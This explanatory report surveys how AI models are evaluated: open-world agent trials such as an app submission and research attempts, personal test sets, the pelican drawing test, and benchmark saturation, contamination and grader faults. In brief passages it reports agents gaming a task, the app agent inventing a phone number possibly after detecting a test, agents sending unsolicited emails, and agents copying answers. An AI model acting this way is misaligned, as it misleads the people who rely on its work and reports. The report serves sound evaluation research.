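The C compiler counts even though it was built in a sandbox, because it meets the other four criteria. Using an agent for something new also counts if someone publicly and systematically documents what the agent did and what people did.

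The criteria are at one end of a range of tests. As models master the simpler tests, evaluators move on to richer ones that take more work.

| Kind of test | Example | What testers can learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Question-and-answer benchmark** | Multiple-choice science questions | How broad a model's knowledge is | Few people use models this way, and the best models are close to full marks |
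| **Open-ended chat benchmark** | Requests from ordinary users | How good its free-form answers are | Exchanges are short |
| **Agent benchmark, outcome only** | Bug fixes that must pass tests | Whether the agent completed a realistic task | The score leaves out how it did so |
| **Agent benchmark with log analysis** | METR's time-horizon tasks | How the agent succeeded, failed or cheated | Tasks are still predefined and sandboxed |
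| **Open-world evaluation** | Publishing an app | Whether an agent can finish a long task amid real obstacles | Results are hard to repeat or compare |

Human help can decide whether an AI system completes a task. Dimitris Papailiopoulos and collaborators asked two coding agents to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Both agents failed and gamed the task when they worked alone, but one succeeded with human guidance. A report that mentioned only the success would be true, but many readers would take it as evidence that the agent had worked independently.

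Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge the method's limits. With only one run or a few, chance may affect the results more than the difference between two agents does, so these evaluations cannot rank models. Judging the result may require an expert and a lot of time. When people intervene, nobody can cleanly separate the agent's work from theirs. An agent that succeeds next year may also simply have found a solution that somebody posted online in the meantime.

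Logs are also hard to check, because a long task can produce hundreds of millions of tokens, far more than anyone can read closely. *Transect* (2026) presents software for examining such logs and tries it on a single run from the same research programme, to trace how the agent's project unfolded, where it used its computing budget and how it coordinated the helpers to which it delegated work. Such tools make a log easier to search, but automated searches can still miss something important.

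### An agent publishes an iPhone app

The team's programme of open-world evaluations is called CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations). For its first experiment, the researchers deliberately chose a simple app because many benchmarks already covered programming. They wanted to know whether an agent could do everything else: signing the app, writing and hosting a privacy policy, preparing screenshots, filling in Apple's forms and passing a review that neither the agent nor the team controlled.

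The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in an open-source scaffold called OpenClaw. It had a virtual Mac with wide permissions and its own email, code-hosting and Apple developer accounts. Setup took the researchers about eight hours and $50. They told the agent that it was being evaluated and that unnecessary requests for help would count against it, though it could hand over a CAPTCHA. Models often recognise tests even when they aren't told. Being watched might make a model behave better than usual, but it wouldn't give the model the ability to publish an app.

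The team first did two dry runs without contacting Apple's submission or review systems. These exposed faults in the set-up, which the team fixed. The agent also showed some resourcefulness when a command stalled because the Mac was waiting for permission. It took a screenshot, found the "Allow" button and clicked it.

In the real run, the agent took 45 minutes to build a breathing exercise app, publish the privacy policy, complete the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app 10 days later without raising any objections, so the run didn't show how the agent would have handled a rejection, which may be the hardest part of the process.

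People stepped in five times. The researchers attributed four of the interventions to Apple's requirements or their own set-up: approving two-factor authentication, which Apple deliberately protects from automated clicks; logging in to the developer account; restarting OpenClaw after a crash; and prompting the agent to ask for approval before it published the app. They judged the fifth avoidable. The agent asked for help because it could not find credentials they had already given it. After a team member gave it a hint, it briefly searched its memory, found a stored access key it had overlooked, and continued.

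The agent made a more worrying error that went unnoticed until later. It made up a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one. The researchers suggest that it may have done so because it had detected that it was in an evaluation. Apple still approved the app. It works well except for a sound switch that does nothing, though a store screenshot has visible formatting errors.

The run cost about $1,000, but only about $25 of that went on building and submitting the app. Nearly all the rest was spent checking for Apple's decision every five minutes, instead of OpenClaw's default of every 30. Partway through, without being told to save money, the agent changed how it checked and cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3.

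This supports the fairly specific claim that an agent can build a simple app and take it through Apple's review if a person handles the sign-in steps. One run gives almost no information about how often that would work, but even a low success rate could allow the flood of spam apps that concerned the researchers. If Apple rejected nine out of ten apps, a spammer would still pay only about $250 for each one that got through, and the eight hours of preparation would be needed just once. The team warned Apple four weeks before publishing the result.

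### Agents attempt original research

The second experiment set a harder task, and its results were much less favorable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research that has no fixed score to improve. They used a method they call *shadow evaluation*. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave each to an agent. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work as conference reviewers would. The agents could not look up the answers because the papers were not public, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

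One paper was about how language models take on personas and how far people can control them. The other called for a way to detect when data in tables no longer resemble the data a model was built for. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for experiments. The researchers stepped in to repair a scaffold fault, extend the deadline by 24 hours and ask for a more readable rewrite.

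The agents handled all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

Both papers failed as research, though. On a six-point scale, one scored 2 ("Reject") and the other 1 ("Strong Reject"). The agents began with sensible ideas, much like the human authors' early ones, then dropped them after small and unconvincing tests. One planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that none could. Viet Nguyen, the author who graded that paper, called this step "highly non-scientific". When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims but never started over. Both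 finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

To test whether the OpenClaw scaffold was holding the model back, the team repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, both made by OpenAI. This agent found a better dataset but otherwise made many of the same mistakes. It also managed its budget badly in the opposite way, spending the full $3,000 in just over two days. Because two models failed in similar ways in two scaffolds, a faulty scaffold is a less likely explanation.

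The result is still weaker evidence than the app. It comes from two research questions and five runs, two of them pilots. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. They also say that their co-authors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, judgement or something else. Anthropic had limited what Claude Fable 5 could do in advanced AI research, so the team could not test the company's strongest model.

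Newer models have since overtaken both models in the experiment. One good paper would be enough to refute the claim that AI agents cannot do open-ended research. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) said in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that they planned to repeat the evaluations regularly with improved models and scaffolds.

The research agents' failure is less puzzling when compared with the Riemann proof. Lean can check whether a proof is correct, and a mathematician chose the direction, according to Alpöge. The research agents had to choose their own direction and decide when their work was good enough, and they did both badly. The comparison is loose because the models and fields differ, but it suggests that people should be cautious about applying judgments from tasks with a clear test of success to tasks without one.

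### Rules for an informative demonstration

Kapoor and colleagues draw several rules for running demonstrations from these projects. One is that the team should begin by stating what it is measuring and what a success would imply. People argued about the C compiler and an AI-built web browser partly because nobody had made clear whether the projects were meant to test an agent's ability to work productively for a long time or its ability to produce software that people could use.

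The team should then do dry runs to find faults in the scaffold before they spoil the real attempt. It should decide in advance what help people may give the agent, and record when, why and how they gave it. A person or an automated monitor should watch the agent while it works. In AI Village, a long-running project that gives groups of agents real-world goals, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. A monitor might also have caught the invented phone number before Apple received it.

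Afterwards, the team should study the logs as well as the outcome, looking for shortcuts, false statements and places where the agent got stuck. It should report the cost alongside the result, because on many tasks agents keep improving as the budget grows. It should also publish the logs so that outsiders can look for what the team missed.

Kirgis and colleagues add some safeguards against bias from evaluators' own expectations. They collected forecasts before sharing any results, and they recommend that evaluators disclose their views about AI, report disagreements over what a result means and include people with different expectations. Evaluators could also announce each task before the first attempt. CRUX makes its own plans public but doesn't include this in its rules for others. Announcing tasks in advance hardly matters for showing that an AI can do a task at all, but anyone estimating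 a success rate from published demonstrations needs to know about the unpublished failures.

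## Why some observers rely on their own testing

People who try a model on their own work see its failures, including those nobody would bother to publish. They also choose the tasks, so the results show how well the model does work they need done. A lawyer who wants help with leases would learn little from a programming benchmark or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. She could learn a fair amount in an afternoon by giving a model a few old leases whose problems she already knows.

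Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor, writes about working with AI in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. In the post *Giving your AI a Job Interview*, he argues that companies shouldn't choose a model on benchmark scores alone, just as nobody would hire a vice-president on exam results alone. He accepts that benchmarks, taken together, seem to measure some underlying ability. But the few he considers robust cover mathematics, science, reasoning and coding, so they offer little help to anyone comparing models as writers or business advisers.

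In one of his own tests, Mollick pitched several models a company that delivers guacamole by drone. He asked each model ten times to rate the idea from 1 to 10. He would have given it a 2 at most. Each model's ratings were fairly consistent, but they differed widely between models. Grok's were enthusiastic, while those from GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 were more sceptical. A benchmark would struggle to score a question like this because it has no answer key. But if a firm relied on one of these models for advice, the advice would lean the same way every time.

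Mollick thinks an informal feel for a model can be enough for one person's daily use. Sean Goedecke, who writes about software engineering, thinks even getting that feel takes much longer than an interview. In *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good*, Goedecke recalls the mood was very negative when GPT-5 came out in 2025. Three months later, a version of it had become his preferred model for programming with agents. It was slower than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but in his experience it solved more of the hard problems.

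He gives an agent the same task he is working on. If the agent fails, he has lost little time, and if it succeeds, he gets a second opinion. Judging a model this way takes months because "you have to actually do the work" to know whether its solution is any good. He has little faith in quick trials because strong models sometimes fail particular trick questions for no obvious reason, and simple word puzzles have become too easy to tell models apart. His method is also limited, since a person can't easily rank two models that are both better than they are at the job.

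In *Why you should maintain a personal LLM coding benchmark*, the programmer Edward Yang (ezyang) recommends reusing those months of experience by saving the tasks that a leading model failed on the first try. For example, he wanted to turn recordings of a computer terminal into plain text, and the only suitable program produced animated images. He asked a model to rewrite it, but the new version didn't quite match the original's rule for when to start a new frame. Because Yang had already worked out what was wrong, he could write an automatic check for it. A new model can now attempt all his saved tasks in minutes.

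Yang took the approach from Nicholas Carlini, a researcher who drew nearly 100 tests from his own conversations with models. It works best for small, self-contained programs. Most of Yang's work with models is changing existing projects, and to save a change as a test, he has to keep a snapshot of the whole project and a way to run it. A personal test set can therefore become weighted towards small, self-contained tasks, for the same reason that benchmarks do.

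### What scores can miss

In the survey by Itzhak and colleagues, 82% of the 51 respondents said they had tested a model informally with their own prompts or tasks. The researchers also asked what benchmarks fail to measure well and what people do in their own tests. The table pairs the answers and adds an example of what a tester might look for.

| Quality | Benchmarks measure it poorly | People test it themselves | What to look for |
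|---|---|---|---|
| **Fit to a workflow** | 61% | 74% | Can the answer go straight into the document or project? |
| **Style and tone** | 41% | 49% | Would the tester send this email under their own name? |
| **Handling of vague requests** | 34% | 45% | Does the model ask a useful question or make a sensible assumption? |
| **Consistency** | 32% | 39% | Does the same request get an equally good answer five times in a row? |

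Most of these qualities are hard to score with a fixed rule. A benchmark task usually needs one agreed standard, so its makers remove vagueness from the instructions. But real requests are often vague, and two people may reasonably want different things from the same words. Consistency is the exception, because testers can measure it by running a benchmark several times.

The survey can't show how common such testing is among ordinary users, because the researchers recruited mostly technical volunteers through social media. Although 86% of respondents had encountered a model that felt different from its scores, one such model was enough for a yes, so the figure is limited evidence against benchmarks. When the researchers asked how closely impressions matched benchmark results in general, half of those who answered chose 5 or 6 on a seven-point scale, and nobody chose 1 or 7.

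Itzhak and colleagues also collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites. They used language models to pick out the individual tests and checked the results by hand. They chose the 40 comparisons for variety and concrete detail, so the collection shows the range of what people do but not how often they do it. The researchers concluded that people personalise both what they ask and how they judge the answer.

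They then ran an automated experiment to see whether this personalisation changes which model is preferred. They took short Python exercises from existing benchmarks and invented four users, from a beginner to an advanced developer. A language model rewrote each exercise as each user might have asked it. The beginner's version, for example, mentioned a statistics course and asked for a simple explanation. Other language models then compared two models' answers from the user's point of view. A correct answer ranked above an incorrect one. When both were correct or both were incorrect, the comparison depended on qualities such as clarity and fit to the user's work.

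The judges preferred GPT-5.1 to the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B for the beginner in only 3% of comparisons with the original wording, but in 77% with the personalised wording. Neutral rewording barely changed the result. Correctness explains little of the original result, because both models solved nearly all the original exercises. The researchers noticed that GPT-5.1 often gave short answers that went straight to the solution, while GPT-OSS-20B wrote more like a tutor. A beginner may want a tutor, but only the personalised prompts asked for one.

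This experiment used simulated users, and its main judges were language models, which leaves two serious doubts. One is that GPT-5.1 both wrote the personalised prompts and was one of the judges. When another model wrote the prompts and GPT-5.1 didn't judge, its share rose from 4% to only 40%, still a large shift but no longer a win.

The other doubt is whether people would agree with the language models that acted as judges. Six graduate students compared a small sample of the answers. They agreed with the judges 89% of the time on the original prompts but only 50% of the time on the personalised ones, where they agreed with each other only 40% of the time. Several said that they had skimmed the longest answers. The experiment is decent evidence that the wording of a request can change which model seems better, but it doesn't show which one real beginners would choose.

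### The pelican on a bicycle

The best-known hands-on test, which began as a joke, is the prompt "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". Simon Willison, a programmer with a widely read blog about language models, gives it to new models. An SVG is a picture stored as text that lists shapes with their positions and colours. The model has to write this list, usually without seeing the result. To do it well, the model has to include the right parts of a bicycle, connect them correctly and put the bird's feet where they would go.

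In *Pelicans on a bicycle*, Willison (2024) said he chose a pelican on a bicycle partly because he was fairly sure no such files existed for models to learn from. In *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (2026), he added that pelicans and bicycles are both hard to draw and that pelicans can't ride bicycles. A model therefore can't just reproduce a familiar picture.

For about a year and a half, better models generally drew better pelicans. The first drawings were junk, but by February 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro was producing usable illustrations. Drawing a pelican this way takes knowledge, spatial reasoning and accurate code, which may partly explain the pattern. But scores on quite different benchmarks also tend to rise together, so almost any hard and unfamiliar task might have tracked the general quality of models over that period.

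The link between how well a model draws and how useful it is failed on April 16, 2026, when Willison tried two new models. He ran a compressed, 21-gigabyte version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on his laptop and compared it with Claude Opus 4.7, then Anthropic's latest model. In a blog post that day, Willison (2026) reported that the small model drew a correct bicycle frame and Opus didn't, even on a second try at its highest reasoning setting. He then asked both for a flamingo on a unicycle, a test he had kept secret, and again preferred the small model's picture. This was partly a matter of taste, since he called Opus's flamingo competent but slightly dull and liked the sunglasses on the other one. He very much doubted that the laptop model was more useful than Opus.

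The test had also missed an important improvement in coding ability a few months earlier. In *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, Willison (2026) calls the pelicans that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 drew in November 2025 "pretty terrible". Yet he thinks coding agents became reliable enough for everyday use with those two models. According to *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (Willison, 2026), Opus 4.5 was the first model he had used in Claude Code that generally got things right by default. He learned this from his daily programming and could not have learned it from the drawings. His experience supports Goedecke's view that real work reveals more than a quick test, though it is one programmer's account of his own tasks.

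### Did AI companies train for the pelican?

Companies have a reason to train their models for a famous prompt, but doing so would make the drawings a poor guide to anything else. In *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, Willison (2025) argued that companies that did this would get caught. If a model drew an excellent pelican on a bicycle, he would ask it to draw other animals on other vehicles and see whether those drawings were noticeably worse.

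Dylan Castillo ran that check in July 2026 for about $80 and reported it in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?* (Castillo, 2026). He combined eight animals with six vehicles to make 48 prompts, then ran each prompt three times on seven models from different companies, producing 1,008 drawings. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated the animal, the vehicle and how well the two fitted together, each from 1 to 5.

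Castillo found little evidence that anyone had trained on the prompt. Pelicans ranked sixth of the eight animals, bicycles ranked fifth of the six vehicles, and the pelican on a bicycle ranked 42nd of the 48 combinations. A low rank might only mean that a drawing is difficult, so he also estimated whether each model drew the pelican on a bicycle better than its other drawings and the other models' results would predict. None of the seven models had a statistically significant advantage. The largest was 0.35 points, for GLM-5.2, and chance could easily have produced it.

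The check could have missed a modest effect, because the margins of error averaged about 0.6 points either way on a five-point scale. It also relied on a single AI judge, whose ratings Castillo didn't compare with people's. Because he compared the models with one another, he could have concluded that a drawing was easier when in fact all seven models shared an advantage on it.

More importantly, the check can't detect a company that trains its models to draw SVGs in general, since all 48 combinations would improve together. In his blog notes, collected as *242 posts tagged "llm-release"*, Willison names Google as the only company whose staff he knows to have worked specifically on SVG drawing. Such training does make models better at drawing, and it isn't cheating. But it can weaken the link between how well a model draws pelicans and how useful it is for other work, which was the reason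 for looking at pelicans.

Responding to Castillo's check (2026), Willison called his own test "deeply unscientific" and said he had tried other animals and vehicles only at random. He still has each new model draw pelicans, but the drawings are now less informative. In November 2026 he judged the pelicans from Muse Ember, a cheap model from Meta, comparable to those from a model that costs 40 times as much.

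Willison has since added a harder prompt, for an animation of Yonkers, a city just north of New York, standing up as a giant robot and stomping around its neighbours. He notes under *161 posts tagged "pelican-riding-a-bicycle"* that Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon handled the transformation better than OpenAI's two GPT-6.2 models. Benchmark makers also introduce harder tests when theirs become too easy, but Willison can replace his in an afternoon.

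### How to keep a private test set

Half of the people who answered Itzhak and colleagues' question about test prompts said they made them up as they went along. Only 10% had a consistent set. Without one, a tester who tries a new model in March and another in June may be comparing two sets of questions as much as two models. A better routine takes a few hours to set up:

1. **Choose tasks with answers you can check.** Finished work is a good source, because you already know what was right. Include routine jobs, difficult ones and at least one vague request. Write down what would count as a success before you read any answers.
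2. **Keep the tasks private.** Don't post them, and opt out of having your conversations used for training if the service allows it. Change the names and numbers from time to time, as Castillo changed the animals, to see whether a success carries over to a similar task.
3. **Repeat each task.** Start a new conversation every time, with any memory feature turned off, so that earlier answers can't help. Three to five runs are enough to expose an erratic model, though far too few to measure a success rate precisely.
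4. **Hide the model's name where possible.** Ask a colleague, or a short program, to remove the names and shuffle the answers before you judge them. A familiar writing style may still give a model away.
5. **Record what you tested.** Note the date, the exact model version, the app or scaffold, the reasoning setting and the tools available, along with the cost and time.
6. **Keep a list of near misses.** These are tasks that current models just fail, and they are the first ones to try on a new model.

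Willison's notes show why the fifth step matters, even though it is easy to skip. Claude Fable 5.2 used 128,000 tokens at its highest reasoning setting and returned no picture, but it drew a good pelican one setting lower.

Suppose the manager of a small charity follows this routine to choose between two models, running each task five times. The results are invented.

| Task | What counts as success | Model A | Model B |
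|---|---|---|---|
| **Check last year's draft budget** | Finds the three errors the auditor found, with no false alarms | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| **Summarise a grant report** | Under 200 words, with every figure correct | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| **"Tidy up this donor list"** | Merges duplicates and deletes nobody without asking | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| **Match two years of receipts to the accounts** | The totals agree | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

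Overall, the models did almost equally well, with 10 successes for A and 11 for B. Those totals don't help the manager, who has good reason to try A on budgets and keep it away from the donor list. If both models got the receipts nearly right, that task belongs on the list of near misses. When a new model gets it right in all five runs, she will know that a job she has been doing by hand may be worth giving to the model.

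Yang would go further and publish such tests. He argues that they would show developers what users need and help people build better open models, and he imagines "a Wikipedia of Coding Benchmarks". But published tests can end up in training data. A tester can get some of the benefits of both publishing and secrecy by publishing a few tasks and holding back similar ones, as Willison did with his flamingo.

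A list of only failures can also make a new model look better than it is. Suppose the manager saves 20 tasks that her current model failed, and a new model solves 12 of them. The current model starts at zero because she chose only tasks it had failed, and it might solve several on another try. The new model might also fail jobs that the current one does well, and those jobs aren't on the list. To compare them fairly, she has to run both models again on the near misses and on her routine work.

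## Does a higher score mean better work?

The charity's manager can see whether a model found the errors in her budget. Someone reading a leaderboard sees only scores, and has to assume that the model with the higher score would do better work. Critics of benchmarks doubt this because the best scores are often too close to compare, models may have been trained on the answers, and automatic graders pass work an employer would send back. People who build benchmarks reply that testers can find and fix many of these faults, and that some faults make scores too low.

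Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks in which agents fix bugs in real software. The original appeared in 2023 and drew its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. SWE-bench Verified (2024) is a subset of 500 tasks that engineers checked. SWE-Bench Pro is a harder successor, and Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on a repaired version of it.

### When the best models tie

To find out how common saturation is, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text-only benchmarks, mostly ones that AI companies use in their own reports or that researchers often cite. For each benchmark they compared the best score with the fifth-best. If *R* is the gap between those two scores divided by its standard error, their saturation index is

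exp(−*R*²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap between the top models' scores is small compared with the margin of error, and close to 0 when the scores clearly differ. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the researchers call high, and 14 of those reached 0.9.

The count of saturated benchmarks depends heavily on one choice in the method. Benchmarks range from a few dozen tasks to several hundred thousand, so to keep size from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error as though a benchmark of *n* tasks had only √*n*. Take a benchmark of 400 tasks on which the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 92%. Its index is 0.86 (high) if it counts as 20 tasks, but 0.05 (low) if it counts as 400. When they used the actual number of tasks instead, the benchmarks kept much the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same one of the index's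 five bands. "Nearly half are saturated" is therefore a rough figure, and comparisons between types of benchmark are more reliable.

Benchmarks curated by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age, but crowdsourced benchmarks tend to be older, so age may explain some of the difference. Keeping the test data private made no visible difference. Only four of the 60 benchmarks did this, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit, but the result is plausible because private data stops a model from memorising the answers but not from getting better at that type of question. Larger benchmarks were also less saturated, partly because the saturation formula uses the standard error, which shrinks as the number of tasks grows.

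If five models tie at 97%, they have probably mastered the task, and anyone who needs it done can pick the cheapest. If they tie at 40%, they still can't do most of the work. The index can be high in both cases because it uses the best score so far to estimate the ceiling.

Careful construction can delay a benchmark's saturation. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, came out at the end of 2023 and took about two years to saturate, even though reasoning models arrived in that time. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, points to the effort that went into it. Several experts reviewed each question, and they tried questions from one another's fields to confirm that, for instance, physicists found the chemistry questions hard.

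### Answers in the training data

Contamination raises a score because a model can recall a solution instead of working it out. Recalling one detail can be enough if the hidden tests check for it and the instructions don't mention it.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company's own model, GPT-5.2, solved 31 tasks that the company had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the instructions never explicitly asked for. The model's written reasoning shows that it used memorized information about roughly which version of Django, a toolkit for building websites, had introduced the setting. A programmer who knows Django well might remember that too, so this isn't exactly cheating. But such a memory doesn't help with the bugs people want agents to fix, which nobody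 has fixed yet.

To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had each task's description, the human fix and the tests, and it had up to 15 turns to get details from the other model. A second model judged how much the answers revealed. When they revealed a lot, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away itself. All three models reproduced specific parts of some tasks. Gemini gave details of the problem and the fix, down to the line numbers, when given only a task's ID.

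These probes are convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but they don't measure how many points of a score come from memory. OpenAI also found signs that models do better on tasks they have seen, but widely discussed bugs may also be easier to fix, which would produce the same pattern. Still, although OpenAI had created SWE-bench Verified and had some reason to defend it, the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 and urged other developers to do the same.

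Testers have simpler ways to catch memorised answers. They can alter the details of a question, as Castillo did with the pelican, or compare a model's results on tasks published before and after its developer collected the training data. If the model does much worse on altered or newer tasks that are no harder, memorisation is a likely explanation. To prevent contamination, benchmark makers can protect files with a password or add a canary string, a unique marker that lets developers filter a file out of their training data if they look for it. An agent with internet access may also find the answer during the test, as the one that copied fixes from GitHub did.

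### Training toward the test

A company can raise a model's benchmark score without using leaked answers by training the model on thousands of similar tasks. The model does get better at that type of task, but it may not get better at the other work that people hoped the score represented.

Outsiders can rarely tell when a company has trained on tasks that resemble a benchmark, because they don't see the training data and have no copied text to look for. Epoch AI's Burnham points out that this can happen even with a hidden benchmark, since a company may buy similar tasks by chance. He suggests keeping two hidden benchmarks of very different types, such as office work and video games, and checking whether scores on both rise together. If they do, something general may be improving, although the company could have bought training tasks for both.

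Burnham also thinks critics underrate how widely such training helps. Coding agents have become useful for many jobs that don't obviously resemble any public benchmark, perhaps because companies train them on many more tasks than outsiders know about. A programmer with one of those jobs benefits whatever the reason, but the reason matters for more unusual work, which companies may never have trained a model to do.

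### Code that passes the tests but fails review

A model can also earn full marks for poor work on a task it has never seen, because an automatic grader checks only what its makers thought to test. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured how often this happens. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into an open-source project, from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 fixes by five AI models without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

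Reviewers are inconsistent, so METR mixed in 47 human fixes that the projects had originally accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them this time. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, which turns a rate of 34% into an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic grader's, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected fixes didn't solve the problem, or solved it but broke something else. Others worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions.

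The study also compares successive models. Maintainers approved Claude Opus 4's fixes hardly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but on many tasks where the earlier model had failed the tests, Opus 4 produced working fixes that fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. Higher scores did go with better code, but a project that counted only accepted fixes would have noticed almost no change between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4. Across all five models, the maintainers' scores rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the grader's. METR treats this difference as weak evidence because it shrinks to 4 points, with a standard error of 12, among models that led the field when they came out.

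The models' limited ability probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The agents had one attempt each, while human contributors usually revise their work after a reviewer comments. Better prompts would probably have prevented many of the complaints about quality. The maintainers were also reviewing old problems without their usual automatic checks. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the size of the gap may be quite different today. Even so, the gap is a reason not to assume that a model scoring 60% would fix 60% of a project's bugs.

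### When scores are too low

Automatic graders also reject good work. For its February report, OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task and found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that the instructions didn't specify, such as the name of a function. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the instructions didn't require. The other 5.1% had other faults.

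That 59.4% is the share of faulty tasks among the 138 that OpenAI audited. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model had trouble with, which are the most likely to be faulty. The figure amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%, plus any faults among the 362 that OpenAI didn't audit. Epoch AI's estimate for the whole benchmark was 5% to 10%. If 82 tasks are close to impossible, a model that has never seen the answers would be unlikely to score much above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so models had far less room to improve than the 19 points between that score and 100%.

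METR's study seems to conflict with this, but its evidence comes from a small check. Its maintainers also reviewed some fixes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and the grader had rejected a good fix on only one task. The true rate could still be as high as 19%. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every fix that failed the tests, so if good fixes fail more often than the check suggests, the 24-point gap is somewhat too large.

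OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement but later found similar faults in it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Five engineers then examined each one and judged 249 of them broken. A separate review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks.

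Most of the faults make scores too low, because tests are too strict or instructions omit a requirement or mislead. But some tests check too little, which makes scores too high. The engineers named this the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks.

The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks were sound, the model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have benefited from lax tests, guessed the missing requirements, or remembered or looked up the answers. So its score may include some bad fixes and leave out some good ones.

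A sound task can still produce a misleadingly low score if the tester stops too soon. On MirrorCode, agents rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy they can run but whose code they can't read. Before the benchmark's release, Tom Adamczewski, who helped develop it, described early results on Epoch AI's podcast. The best agents could rebuild a text converter whose original has about 16,000 lines of code, a job he guessed would take an unaided engineer several weeks. They hadn't finished the hardest programs, of around 100,000 lines, within about a billion tokens, but his best guess was that they would with more.

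Cotra also thinks agents can do more than a simple reading of their time horizons suggests. Agents have written a web browser and a C compiler, jobs that would take people many weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than most people expected. Both jobs came with very exact specifications, so they are weaker evidence about long projects whose goals are vague.

Other conditions can lower a score. In Starace's comparison, Claude Opus 4.7 scored up to 28 points lower with a weak scaffold. Blocking websites keeps agents from copying answers, but it may also cut them off from manuals and forums that any working programmer would use. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models did worse when the instructions framed the work as safety research.

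Low scores are most dangerous when a company or regulator uses them to show that a model can't do something. Before Claude Mythos 5 came out in June, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to quickly set an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve, and METR concluded that setting a limit by testing alone would require more hard tasks.

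### Work that a computer can't mark

Computers can check bug fixes, though imperfectly, but they can't check most office work, so some benchmark makers pay people to grade it. Two of these benchmarks gave very different impressions early in 2026.

OpenAI's GDPval covers a wide range of professional work. The model receives the documents it needs and usually produces another document. The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, consists of real freelance projects from Upwork, most of which call for images or other media. Graders see the client's brief, the AI's work and the human work the client accepted, then judge whether the AI's work would probably have satisfied the client too.

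When Burnham discussed the two benchmarks on Epoch AI's podcast, models scored close to the ceiling on GDPval but far below it on the Remote Labor Index. Graders of the Index's freelance projects seldom had to make fine distinctions. Burnham recalled that a request for a Superman logo had produced an unrecognisable blob. Models have improved a lot since then, so that example doesn't show what the best ones can draw now. Both benchmarks sample paid work, but their results depend heavily on which tasks they include. A business that looked only at GDPval would have badly overestimated what models could do for a freelance designer.

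In more recent tests, models also fell short when people judged their work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee, including the two in the title, which lead its capability index. A record score therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can do a researcher's job. The index may still rank the models correctly, because the two leaders could have done the best work of the six and still missed the standard.

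The suite that Kinniment and colleagues published in November goes further in testing work that depends on judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful. This should not be quoted as a success rate of zero, because the wording has passed through two news outlets and the result depends heavily on what the researchers meant by "useful". In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

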